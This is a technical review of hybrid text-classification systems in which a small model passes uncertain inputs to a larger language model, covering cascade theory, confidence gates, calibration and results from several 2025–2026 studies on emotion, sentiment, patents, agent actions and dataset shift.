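The small model was confident in the 60 wrong labels among the messages it kept, so the LLM never sees those messages. Even a perfect LLM couldn't raise the system's accuracy above 94%. Raising that limit takes a better uncertainty score or a higher escalation rate, but a higher rate also sends the LLM more messages that the small model labeled correctly, which the LLM may get wrong.

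Suppose the shop launches several new products and the small model's accuracy drops to 70%. The gate still escalates 200 messages, 100 of which the small model had labeled correctly. Of its 300 errors, 200 are confident errors among the kept messages, so the cap falls to 80%, below the 85% the small model reached alone before the change. If the LLM rescues and breaks labels at the same rates as before, it rescues about 56 and breaks about 18, and accuracy rises only to about 74%. The escalation rate is 20% in both cases, so an engineer who monitors only that rate would not notice the drop in accuracy.

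### Why the LLM does worse on the cases it gets

A gate that works well sends the LLM the hard cases, many of which are hard for any model. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) describes this as adverse selection, in which the LLM's error rate is higher on the queries it receives than on queries overall.

In the first example, the LLM labels 140 of the 200 escalated messages correctly, and the system's total accuracy is 88%. Suppose the LLM would also be right on 760 of the 800 messages it never receives, making it 90% accurate on all 1,000. An engineer who knew only that 90% figure might expect it to label 180 of the escalated messages correctly, for a total accuracy of 92%.

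A hybrid beats the LLM alone when the small model is more accurate than the LLM on the messages it keeps, because the two systems differ only on those messages. With the same figures, the small model is right on 92.5% of the kept messages and the LLM would be right on 95%. The hybrid avoids 80% of the LLM calls but is 2 points less accurate than the LLM overall.

The loss from adverse selection depends on how much the cases that are hard for the small model overlap with those that are hard for the large one. Zellinger and Thomson estimate this overlap from the correlation between the models' calibrated confidences, then use it to predict a cascade's accuracy at different thresholds. Thirty or fewer labeled examples were enough for a useful estimate.

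A test from November 2026 shows how large the overlap can be. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to two versions of the language model Qwen3. The small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 49.5% right. The larger one, with 1.7 billion, got 67.5% right. Choosing the right model for every question would have given 76.5%. These three figures fix the share of questions in each group:

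| | 1.7B model right | 1.7B model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model right | 40.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.6B model wrong | 27.0% | 23.5% |

Nearly half of the small model's errors were questions that the larger model also got wrong. Escalating those adds cost and no accuracy.

Escalating a random 20% of the questions should give an accuracy of 49.5 + 0.2 × (67.5 − 49.5), or 53.1%. Khan and T measured 53.0% for random escalation and 53.9% for escalating the 20% with the highest entropy. A perfect gate would have reached 69.5%. At an escalation rate of 10%, the random and entropy gates both gave 51.3%, although entropy detected the small model's errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.686.

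Asking the small model each question a second time did better. Khan and T shifted the answer options by one position and escalated the questions on which the model's original answer then got the lowest probability. This gave 56.7% at the same escalation rate. It also found some confident errors. In one case, the small model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.894, which fell to 0.090 after the shift.

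The extra reading isn't worth its cost if a larger model is available. It takes a full run of the small model on every question, while the larger model costs 3.2 times as much per question but runs on only a fifth of them. For the same total cost, a gate using entropy could skip the extra reading, escalate 51% of the questions and reach 61.3% accuracy.

### Bouchard's identity

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives an exact expression for how much a gate gains over random escalation. Random escalation is a natural baseline because its accuracy moves in a straight line, from the small model's accuracy when it escalates nothing to the LLM's when it escalates everything. At each escalation rate, the gain is the hybrid's accuracy minus the height of that line. For two models, the average gain over all rates from 0 to 1 is:

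```
average gain = a_S (1 − a_S) (A_S − ½)  −  a_L (1 − a_L) (A_L − ½)
```

The symbols are:

- a_S is the small model's accuracy on all inputs, and a_L is the LLM's.
- A_S is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers.
- A_L is the AUROC of the same confidence for the LLM's answers. It is the chance that an input the LLM gets right has higher small-model confidence than one the LLM gets wrong.

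To prove the formula, let ρ be an input's rank by the small model's confidence, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. As the escalation rate goes from 0 to 1, the gate escalates this input for a fraction 1 − ρ of the rates. Random escalation would do so for half of them on average, so the gate's extra share is ½ − ρ. Escalating an input adds one right answer if only the LLM is right and removes one if only the small model is right. The gate's average gain over random escalation is therefore the average of (LLM right − small model right) × (½ − ρ), with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This equals the covariance of ρ with the small model's correctness minus its covariance with the LLM's correctness. For any yes/no outcome with average *a*, the covariance with ρ is a(1 − a)(AUROC − ½), which gives the formula.

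With the accuracies from the first example, 0.85 and 0.90, the first term is 0.1275 × 0.30, or 3.8 points, if A_S is 0.80. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the LLM's errors, A_L is 0.5 and the second term is zero, so the average gain is the full 3.8 points. The gain falls to 2.0 points when A_L is 0.70 and to 0.7 points when A_L is 0.85.

A confidence score that mostly tracks difficulty shared by both models gains little accuracy. It predicts the LLM's errors as well as the small model's, so the LLM's new errors cancel much of the gain from its corrections. A gate needs a score that is low where the LLM can correct the small model's answer and high where it might replace a right answer with a wrong one. Inputs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gain.

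The factors a(1 − a) also matter, since they are largest at 50% accuracy and shrink to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. If the LLM is almost never wrong, the second term nearly vanishes and A_S accounts for almost all of the gain, so a stronger LLM makes shared difficulty less damaging. The identity gives an average over all escalation rates, so a gate with a small average gain may still do well at a particular rate.

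#### Testing the effect of shared difficulty

Bouchard tested this with artificial scores, built from the answer key so that A_S stayed at about 0.80 or 0.90 while a component of difficulty shared by all the models grew stronger. With A_S at 0.80 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, A_L rose from 0.616 to 0.855 as the shared component grew, and the average gain fell from 3.2 points to 0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the average gain fell from 2.6 points to −4.6, which is worse than escalating at random. At the strongest setting, the gain was negative in six of ten comparisons, although the scores detected the small model's errors as well as before.

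Real scores fall between these extremes. The table shows results for a scorer that Bouchard trained on token probabilities to predict whether the small model's answer is right. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, MATH contains competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

| Benchmark | A_S | A_L | Average gain over random escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.779 | 0.654 | 3.2 |
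| MMLU | 0.798 | 0.686 | 2.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.782 | 0.692 | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA | 0.748 | 0.624 | 0.6 |
| MATH | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.4 |

On MATH, the small model's confidence predicted the larger model's errors almost as well as its own, and the gain nearly disappeared. On SimpleQA, the gap between the two AUROCs was wide but the gain was still small, probably because the small models were rarely right (the cheapest scored 4.4%, the best model 38.2%). That makes the first factor, a(1 − a), small and the second large.

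#### Two models, three models and routers

Bouchard also measured the accuracy of such cascades at 500 different budgets, using eight models from five providers, ranging from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the five benchmarks. For each budget, Bouchard searched for the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, repeating this for 50 random splits.

Allowing two-model cascades raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points, depending on the benchmark, over the best single model that fit the budget. These gains are larger than those in the table because they are measured against a different baseline. If the budget is slightly too small to run the stronger model on every question, a single-model system has to use the weaker one for all of them, and even escalating questions at random could improve on that.

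Allowing a third model added almost nothing. Across nine confidence scores and the five benchmarks, its average effect ranged from a loss of 2.24 points to a gain of 0.43. Longer cascades often performed slightly better on the questions used to choose them, but this advantage did not reliably hold on new questions. In the tests with artificial scores, the second gate also had a harder task than the first because it received only questions on which the first model had low confidence. The second model's scores therefore covered a narrower range and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

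The conference abstract for an earlier version of Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?* reported that a simple router beat the best cascade on four of the five benchmarks. The current version no longer makes this claim in its abstract, main results or conclusion, and the limitations section includes only the caveat that routing may behave differently. In the earlier results, the router and the best cascade were practically tied on MATH, and the router clearly lost on TriviaQA.

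Bouchard attributed the router's advantage mainly to the cascade having to run the small model on every question. This takes very little compute when the small model is a classifier.

### Gates that weigh both models

If the problem is that the gate uses only the small model's confidence, one remedy is to also estimate how likely the LLM is to answer correctly. This is hard to do without calling the LLM.

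Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters as the small model and the 70-billion version as the large one. Their gate has three parts:

1. For the small model, they compute the probability of each answer option at several of its internal layers as well as the last one. These values show how early and how steadily the model settled on its answer.
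2. For the large model, they train a tiny proxy with 86 million parameters, less than 1% of the small model's size. The proxy reads only the question and predicts how likely the large model is to answer it correctly.
3. A light classifier combines both sets of numbers. They train it to recognise questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right, and the gate escalates when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold.

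The table compares this gate with simpler ones on five sets of questions, giving accuracy in percent averaged over all escalation rates. The sets include BoolQ (yes/no questions), the two ARC sets (school science) and CSQA (common sense).

| Questions | Random | Top-class probability | Small model's layers | Layers + proxy | Layers + large model's real confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
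| ARC-Easy | 82.5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 52.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| CSQA | 46.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |

The full gate beat top-class probability on every set, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Much of that gain came from the small model's internal layers. Adding the proxy for the large model's confidence helped on three sets, by at most a point, and slightly hurt on BoolQ and CSQA. The last column replaces the proxy with the large model's actual confidence, which a working system would not have. Even that added no more than about 1.5 points to the result from the small model's layers alone, so a better proxy could not have improved this gate much.

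Small differences in accuracy can still save many LLM calls. The full gate matched the accuracy that top-class probability reached at 20% escalation while escalating between 8.6% (ARC-Challenge) and 17.8% (CSQA) of questions. The reduction of up to 42.5% that Warren and Dras report is an estimated saving in total computation, although their introduction and conclusion describe it as a cut in escalated questions. It comes from BoolQ, where the gate did better without the proxy.

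In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a version that needs no extra model. They calibrate both models on labeled examples, sort the examples into bins by the small model's confidence, and compute how much higher the large model's average confidence is in each bin. A new input goes to the large model only if this difference is big enough in its bin.

Unlike a plain threshold, this gate can leave the least certain inputs with the small model when the large model is no better on them. But it still sorts inputs by the small model's confidence alone, so it treats two inputs in the same bin alike, even if the large model would correct a wrong answer on one and replace a right answer with a wrong one on the other. When the large model's advantage falls steadily as the small model's confidence rises, the method escalates the same inputs as an ordinary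 threshold.

The method also relies on comparing the two models' calibrated confidences. Hao and colleagues found that calibration worked well for an image classifier, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on new examples from 0.26 to 0.03. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, the gap fell only from 0.18 to 0.09. A gap of 0.09 could hide a modest advantage for the large model. In tests on images, code, mathematics and exam questions, the cascades kept nearly all of the large model's accuracy while the small model handled part of the work. Pairs of similarly strong models did better than either model alone, which would be expected if they made different mistakes.

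Bouchard's experiments are a reason for caution about this approach. Two of the nine scores were trained to predict the difference between the two models' correctness, which is what a gate needs. Bouchard measured how well each score identified questions that the small model got wrong and the larger model got right. With token probabilities as input, training on the difference gave an AUROC of 0.69 on MMLU, against 0.68 for training on the small model's correctness. The two targets gave equal AUROCs on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench. Training on the difference helped noticeably only on SimpleQA, where it raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.53, barely above chance. Giving the scorer an embedding of the question and the small model's answer worked no better. The choice of training target seems to matter less than whether the scorer's inputs contain information about how the models differ.

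### Inputs that no model can resolve

Some inputs are uncertain because they lack the information needed to classify them. A customer who writes "the cover is no good, please sort it out" might want a refund or a repair, and a larger model can't tell which any better than a small one. Suppose that 100 such messages split evenly between *return* and *warranty claim*, and each model guesses independently. The small model gets about 50 right. The LLM then corrects about 25 of the small model's errors but misclassifies about 25 messages that the small model got right, so the shop pays for 100 calls with no gain in accuracy and would do better to ask the customers what they want.

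Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which a more capable model may be able to fill. The second remedy is to escalate only when the uncertainty is epistemic. An ordinary confidence score cannot identify these cases, because both kinds of uncertainty lower it. Khan and T note that ambiguous or mislabeled questions appeared uncertain on all of their scores, and that none of the scores separated these questions from hard ones.

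Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, tried to separate the two kinds in video, where the task was to detect pedestrians. They computed two scores from the internal features of an image network. The aleatoric score measures how far an image region lies from the average of the reference data, on the theory that blur, poor light and partly hidden people push it away. The epistemic score combines three signs that a region is unfamiliar: few similar examples nearby, little variety among the neighbours, and features that change sharply from one layer to the next. Their rule is:

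```
escalate if epistemic score > its threshold  and  aleatoric score ≤ its threshold
```

When both scores are high, the system does not escalate. It reports a wider margin of error instead.

In the main experiment, a controller learned by trial and error to choose among five sizes of one detector for each video frame, based on both uncertainty scores. It used 58.2% less computation than running the largest detector on every frame, and detection quality differed by only 0.4%. With a single combined uncertainty score, the reduction was 44.6%. With that score, the controller kept choosing larger detectors for frames that were merely blurred or dark, where they helped little.

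This is good evidence that the distinction can save computation, but it does not show that a hybrid would become more accurate, and the results may not carry over to text. Kumar and colleagues trained the controller on the same collection of videos they used to evaluate it. They also report that the two scores were almost uncorrelated, but they had chosen the weights in the epistemic score partly to keep the correlation low.

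The aleatoric score is a particular problem for text. It is closely related to the distance scores that flag unfamiliar messages, so a garbled warranty claim and a clearly written job application could both get the same large value. An LLM may be unable to help with the claim, but it could recognise the application as out of scope. Under this rule, a large enough distance keeps both with the small model, which has no correct label for the application.

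## Do hybrids beat both of their parts on familiar data?

Hybrids often beat both of their parts on familiar data, but usually by only a point or two. This tends to happen when a trained classifier passes its uncertain cases to an LLM that has been prompted but not fine-tuned. When the LLM is fine-tuned on the same task, the hybrid mostly ties with the better of the two.

### Emotion recognition

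In September 2026, Udayagiri and colleagues published a detailed test of their emotion-labeling hybrid on three public datasets. IEMOCAP contains acted dialogues between two people, labeled with six emotions. MELD contains scenes from a television drama, labeled with seven emotions. CMU-MOSI contains video blogs labeled positive, neutral or negative.

Their small model is an ensemble that uses logistic regression to combine the outputs of four tree-based classifiers. Its inputs are an embedding of the utterance, the average embedding of the previous five utterances, and a marker for whether the speaker changed. It runs in under 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The LLM, GPT-4o-mini (released in 2024), receives the same five earlier utterances. Udayagiri and colleagues prompted it with no examples, with six examples, and with six examples plus an instruction to reason before answering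 (chain of thought). The gate compares the ensemble's top-class probability with a threshold.

The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to their size. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right with the share of that class's true cases that the model finds. The last column is the probability of seeing a margin this large if the hybrid were no better than the stronger model.

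| Dataset | Ensemble | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt | Hybrid | Escalated | Margin over the better model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.620 | 45.4% | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| MELD | 0.561 | 0.631 | 0.643 | 57.5% | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| CMU-MOSI | 0.725 | 0.814 | 0.824 | 58.6% | 0.010 | 0.38 |

The margin is statistically significant on IEMOCAP and MELD. On CMU-MOSI, which has only 686 test utterances, the margin could easily be due to chance. The hybrid's clear advantage there is its price of $85 per million utterances, compared with $138 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

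Dividing the gains by the escalation rates shows only roughly where they come from, because F1 is not a plain average over utterances. On IEMOCAP, the ensemble led GPT-4o-mini by about 15 points on the utterances it kept, and GPT-4o-mini led by about 5 on the escalated ones. On the other two datasets, the ensemble led by only 2 to 3 points on the utterances it kept, so the hybrid is mostly a cheaper way to get the LLM's accuracy.

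#### Where the two models fail

Udayagiri and colleagues explain the result by the two models failing on different inputs, so that escalation rescues more cases than it breaks. They compared weighted F1 on several groups of utterances:

| Utterances | Number | Ensemble | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, fewer than 5 earlier turns | 155 | 0.537 | 0.633 |
| IEMOCAP, 15 or more earlier turns | 1,157 | 0.598 | 0.518 |
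| IEMOCAP, same emotion as the turn before | 941 | 0.687 | 0.583 |
| IEMOCAP, change of emotion | 681 | 0.464 | 0.473 |
| MELD, disgust or fear | 118 | 0.033 | 0.533 |

The rare classes provide the most convincing evidence. Disgust and fear are scarce in the ensemble's training data, and the ensemble chose either label for only 2 of the 118 MELD utterances whose true label was disgust or fear. On CMU-MOSI it never predicted "neutral", so it got all 30 neutral utterances wrong, while GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled between 13 and 26 of them, depending on the prompt. The 0.533 score probably overstates GPT-4o-mini's performance a little, because it was computed only on true cases of disgust and fear and so ignores false alarms on other utterances.

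The evidence on long conversations is harder to interpret. Udayagiri and colleagues suggest that later turns favour the ensemble because the LLM loses track of earlier ones. But their prompt never included more than five earlier turns, however long the conversation was, so there must be another reason.

A gate can use these differences only if the ensemble is unsure in the cases where the LLM is better. Udayagiri and colleagues checked four properties of the escalated turns, and only a change of emotion or sentiment raised the escalation rate on all three datasets. On IEMOCAP, the gate escalated 53.3% of turns with a change and 39.7% of the others. However, both models do badly on turns with a change, and GPT-4o-mini leads by only 0.009 there. The number of earlier turns was not among the four properties, so it is unknown whether the gate tends to escalate the short conversations on which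 the LLM is stronger.

Utterances from rare classes were escalated more often than average on MELD and CMU-MOSI, but a plain threshold probably still misses many of them. When Udayagiri and colleagues also escalated every MELD utterance with a combined rare-class probability above 0.05 from the ensemble, F1 on disgust and fear rose from 0 to 0.167. Macro F1, which counts every class equally, rose by 4.1 points, but weighted F1 fell slightly.

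#### How well the result holds up

The first problem is that Udayagiri and colleagues chose the threshold on the test data, trying 21 values from 0 to 1 and reporting the best one. The ends of that range are the ensemble alone and the LLM alone, so the best score can't be lower than that of the better model. A win on all three datasets was therefore close to guaranteed, and only the size of the margins is informative. The p-values are valid only for a threshold fixed in advance, so they are too favourable. In a separate simulation with a threshold chosen from 200 labeled utterances, the hybrid still beat both models in most runs.

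The paper also reports two different sets of escalation rates, 45.4%, 57.5% and 58.6% in the main text and 18.8%, 40.9% and 58.6% in a table. The reported costs fit the higher set. On IEMOCAP the ensemble costs $10 per million utterances and the LLM $170, so escalating 45.4% would cost about $83, close to the reported $82, while escalating 18.8% would cost about $40. If the higher rates are right, the LLM handled most of the traffic on two of the three datasets, although according to the abstract the ensemble handled the majority.

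The ranking on MELD changed when Llama 3 8B, also from 2024, replaced GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini beat the ensemble with two of its three prompts, but the ensemble beat Llama with all three. LLMs therefore don't always win on MELD, but the Llama results are some of the best evidence for the hybrid. With no examples in the prompt, Llama scored 0.504 and the ensemble 0.561, while the hybrid scored 0.611 by passing 34.4% of utterances to Llama. An LLM that is worse overall can add five points only if it is right on many of the ensemble's uncertain cases. The exception to the hybrid's gains was IEMOCAP with no examples, where Llama scored 0.466 and the hybrid tied with the ensemble.

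A stronger small model made the benefit less reliable. Udayagiri and colleagues swapped the ensemble for a fine-tuned DistilBERT and kept GPT-4o-mini's answers:

- On IEMOCAP, DistilBERT scored 0.618 alone and 0.630 in the hybrid. Even at the best of 71 thresholds, the difference was not significant.
- On MELD, the hybrid reached 0.645 against 0.632 for GPT-4o-mini, a significant gain, but it escalated 59% of utterances.
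- On CMU-MOSI, the hybrid beat GPT-4o-mini by 0.024 in one training run. Over three runs with the threshold held fixed, its average lead was 0.011 to 0.031, depending on the prompt, and never significant. With one of these thresholds, the share escalated ranged from 12.8% to 67.3% because each run produced a model with differently scaled confidence.

Udayagiri and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the small model having a weakness that the LLM doesn't share. Their comparison with published systems suggests that improving the small model is another option. EmoBERTa, a text-only model fine-tuned for emotion recognition, outscores the hybrid on both IEMOCAP (0.686) and MELD (0.656) without using an LLM.

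LLMs have improved a lot since 2024, so the margins are dated. A current LLM would probably increase the hybrid's lead over the ensemble and shrink its lead over the LLM alone.

### Sentiment, topics and survey answers

*Call My Big Sibling (CMBS)*, a broader study by de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2026), avoids the flaw in threshold selection by choosing the threshold on separate validation data. The researchers paired a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a compact encoder similar to DistilBERT but larger, with Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. They tested the pair on nine two-class sentiment datasets and four topic datasets with 6 to 11 classes, splitting each dataset into five parts and rotating which parts were used for training and testing. The chosen threshold was 0.9 on all five datasets for which they report it.

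The study used Llama both with prompting alone and after fine-tuning on half of the training data. The table shows macro F1 in percent, as simple averages of the scores reported for each dataset.

| Datasets | Llama | RoBERTa alone | Llama alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (9) | prompt only | 93.6 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| Sentiment (9) | half-tuned | 93.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Topics (4) | prompt only | 78.1 | 49.7 | 78.5 |
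| Topics (4) | half-tuned | 78.1 | 78.6 | 80.3 |

With the prompted Llama, the hybrid scored 0.4 to 1.4 points above both models on seven of the nine sentiment datasets. This matches the pattern in emotion recognition, with a threshold chosen fairly. On topic classification, the prompted Llama was far too weak to help, and the hybrid only matched RoBERTa.

Fine-tuning Llama raised the hybrid's accuracy but removed its advantage on sentiment, where the hybrid scored the same as the half-tuned Llama alone. On topics, the hybrid scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than the better of its two models on all four datasets, but the confidence intervals extend about 2 points in each direction. A Llama fine-tuned on all the training data averaged 82.0 on topics, higher than any hybrid.

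De Andrade and colleagues report the share of inputs escalated to the LLM for five datasets, and it ranged from 7.8% to 27.0%. On all five, the LLM did better than the small model on the escalated inputs. For film reviews collected in 2024, the hybrid escalated 7.8% of inputs, on which RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.72 and Llama 0.87. Multiplying that difference by the escalation rate gives a predicted gain of 1.2 points over the whole dataset, close to the measured gain of 1.1.

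De Andrade and colleagues report that the hybrid takes about half as long to run as a fully tuned Llama. Nearly all of that saving comes from tuning Llama on half the data. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, training and testing the half-tuned Llama alone took 6,544 seconds, while the hybrid took 6,917 because it also had to train RoBERTa. Passing only uncertain cases to Llama would start to save time only with many more inputs than a test set contains.

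A smaller study at Walmart found a larger gain with an older LLM, GPT-3.5 from 2022. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted open-ended survey answers into 16 topics in *Best of Both Worlds*. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 of 96%, and GPT-3.5 had 83%. Sending the answers on which RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5 to GPT-3.5 raised F1 to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything.

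That percentage excludes the cost of the labels. Mathur and colleagues estimate about $11,000 for the human annotation that RoBERTa needed, while GPT-3.5, given no examples, labeled the 10,000 test answers for $16. The reason to use the small model here is its accuracy, and current LLMs would probably come much closer to matching it.

### When both models have learned the task

The clearest test with a recent LLM is on patent classification. In *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) assigned technology codes to US patents, which can each have several. They trained on about 50,000 patents from 2006 to 2017 and tested on 10,000 from 2019. The small model was BERT-for-Patents, an encoder pre-trained on patent text, which they fine-tuned with extra weight on rare codes. The LLM was Qwen3.5-9B, released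 in 2026 and fine-tuned on the same patents.

The gate ranked patents by the highest probability the encoder gave any code and sent the least certain ones, a fixed share of the total, to Qwen. For each patent, Qwen received the title and abstract, the encoder's answer, and the encoder's 25 most likely codes with their probabilities and definitions. It then returned a corrected list of codes. If the reply was unusable, the system kept the encoder's answer.

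Emer and colleagues measured micro-F1, which pools all the individual code assignments. The encoder alone scored 0.616 and Qwen alone 0.602.

| Share escalated | Escalated patents: encoder | Escalated patents: hybrid | All patents: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.210 | 0.338 | 0.615 |
| 5% | 0.298 | 0.378 | 0.614 |
| 10% | 0.377 | 0.418 | 0.613 |
| 20% | 0.448 | 0.451 | 0.608 |

The hybrid improved greatly on the escalated patents but was slightly worse than the encoder on the whole test set at every escalation rate. None of the overall differences was significant.

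F1 can rise on the least certain patents without rising over the whole test set, because adding a code to a patent raises F1 only if the chance that the code is right exceeds half of the current F1. Among the 2% least certain patents, where the encoder scores 0.210, a code needs to be right about 11% of the time, compared with 31% over the whole test set. Qwen could return up to seven codes per patent, so it probably added codes that were right often enough to raise F1 on the uncertain patents but not overall. Emer and colleagues treat the gains on escalated patents as evidence that the models complement each other, and recommend the hybrid for a few very uncertain cases. The overall scores support using the encoder alone, especially since escalating 5% of patents used about six times as much energy.

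The result was the same on 10,000 European patents, which neither model had trained on. The encoder scored 0.5820 and the 5% hybrid 0.5822.

#### Calibrating each class separately

Another system from Walmart did raise accuracy over its small model. *AutoRelAnnotator*, by Rokon, Desai and colleagues, rates how well a product matches a search query on a five-point scale. Its cascade starts with an encoder with 184 million parameters, followed by Gemma 2B and then Llama 3 8B (2024), all fine-tuned on 1.2 million labeled pairs. If no stage is confident enough, the three models vote.

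The encoder settled 74.5% of the pairs and escalated the other 25.5%. Overall accuracy was 87.5% for the encoder alone, 88.9% for Llama alone and 89.1% for the cascade. The cascade's 1.6-point gain over the encoder is solid, but its 0.2-point gain over Llama is well within the 0.6-point margin of error. Its advantage over Llama is therefore lower cost, which Rokon and colleagues put at half of Llama's. From their figures, the encoder would have been right on about 77% of the escalated pairs, and the later stages raised this to about 83%.

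Rokon and colleagues calibrated their models in an unusual way. They found that the models were overconfident when predicting the top or bottom grade and underconfident when predicting the three middle grades. For each model and each predicted grade, they used isotonic regression to fit a separate curve that converts raw confidence into the share of predictions at that confidence that were right. The curve can only rise or stay level as confidence increases.

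A single calibration curve for all grades keeps the confidence scores in the same order, but a separate curve for each grade can reorder them. Suppose the encoder gives 0.90 to a "4" and 0.85 to a "2". If "4" predictions at 0.90 are right 80% of the time and "2" predictions at 0.85 are right 92% of the time, separate curves rank the "2" above the "4", and a threshold of 0.85 then sends only the "4" to the large language model.

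| Calibration | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Cascade accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2% |
| One curve for all grades | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| One curve per grade | 0.017 | 89.1% |

The separate curves gave the most accurate cascade even though they were slightly worse calibrated on average, as one would expect if the gate depends mainly on the ranking. The 0.6-point improvement over the single curve is small but significant. Rokon and colleagues fit the curves on 50,000 labeled pairs and refit them every quarter.

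Llama 3 is an old model, but a newer one may not change the results much. Trained human annotators agree with each other on 89% of pairs, so there is little room to score higher on this test.

#### Larger models from the same family

When the two models differ mainly in size, the larger one tends to be better on almost all cases, and the hybrid adds little. Burleigh's hybrids at Khan Academy all performed between their small and large models. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, found a slightly better outcome with "decision models", which score every option on a list without writing any text. Their cascade uses versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters in turn, moving to the next when confidence is below a threshold.

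The best cascade scored higher than the 9-billion-parameter version on six of seven datasets, by margins from 0.2 points on school science questions to 1.8 on news topics. On the seventh, an encyclopedia-topic dataset where all the models score above 99%, it scored 0.2 points lower. The strongest single model on news topics was the 4-billion-parameter one, which the cascade beat by 1.2 points. These are the best cascades Li and Chen found for each dataset, so the gains may be somewhat overstated, as in the emotion-recognition results.

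### Handing over single steps in an agent

An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a calendar and then moving a meeting. One wrong action can ruin the whole task, so a small model's errors add up quickly. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, decides whether to use a larger model for each action rather than once per task. Qwen2.5-1.5B proposes an action, and a light classifier estimates the chance that it is wrong from signals that include token probabilities, whether the action fits the tool's required format, whether repeated proposals agree, and how much harm a mistake could do. Actions that are likely to be wrong go to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024.

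Younesi tested this on 100 scripted tasks involving calendars, email, files and search, with 4.1 actions each on average:

| System | Actions sent to the 7B model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model alone | 0% | 48% |
| One model chosen per task | 30% | 57% |
| Random actions escalated | 30% | 60% |
| Gate on each action | 30% | 69% |
| 7B model alone | 100% | 82% |

The gate completed 21 more tasks than the small model alone and 13 fewer than the large one, recovering over 60% of the difference with 30% of the calls. It significantly outperformed choosing one model per task. This supports deciding at each step, since an action's difficulty may become clear only after the previous action returns its result. The gate also completed nine more tasks than random escalation, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.108).

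Even that lead depends on the small model leaving many errors to fix. In a separate test with 52 single actions, Younesi replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion one. The new model got 88.5% of the actions right, compared with 92.3% for the 7-billion model. When half the actions could be escalated, the gate raised success to 90.4%, and escalating at random raised it to 90.8%.

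## Do hybrids help when the topic or the users change?

A hybrid usually recovers some of the accuracy that a small model loses on new topics or new users. Retraining the small model recovers much more, if engineers can get labeled examples of the new inputs. In a test on fake reviews, passing uncertain cases to the large model added 5 points of accuracy and retraining added 25.

### Do LLMs lose less than small models?

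Escalating unfamiliar inputs makes sense only if the LLM handles them better than the small model. One reason to expect this is that LLMs learn from a broad range of text, whereas a fine-tuned classifier also learns the topics and labeling habits of one dataset.

Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, tested this on exam questions. Each question is labeled with one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills from recalling facts to creating something new. Teachers often disagree about the levels, so a new dataset brings new labeling habits as well as new topics. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, the full-size version of DistilBERT, on one of five question sets at a time and tested it on all five. They prompted GPT-5 without fine-tuning it. The table shows weighted F1.

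| Test set | BERT trained on the same set | BERT trained on another set (average of four) | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, examples and typical verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya (600 questions) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sangodiah (415) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Mohammed (126) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gani (1,200) | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Scaria (1,838) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

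BERT lost 0.28 on average when the question set changed. GPT-5 without examples beat the transferred BERT in 19 of the 20 pairings of training and test set, but it never beat a BERT trained and tested on the same set. The last column is less informative because its examples and verbs came from the test set. Faraji and colleagues scored GPT-5 on every question in each set, apparently including the ones in the prompt. Those could be nearly half of the Mohammed set.

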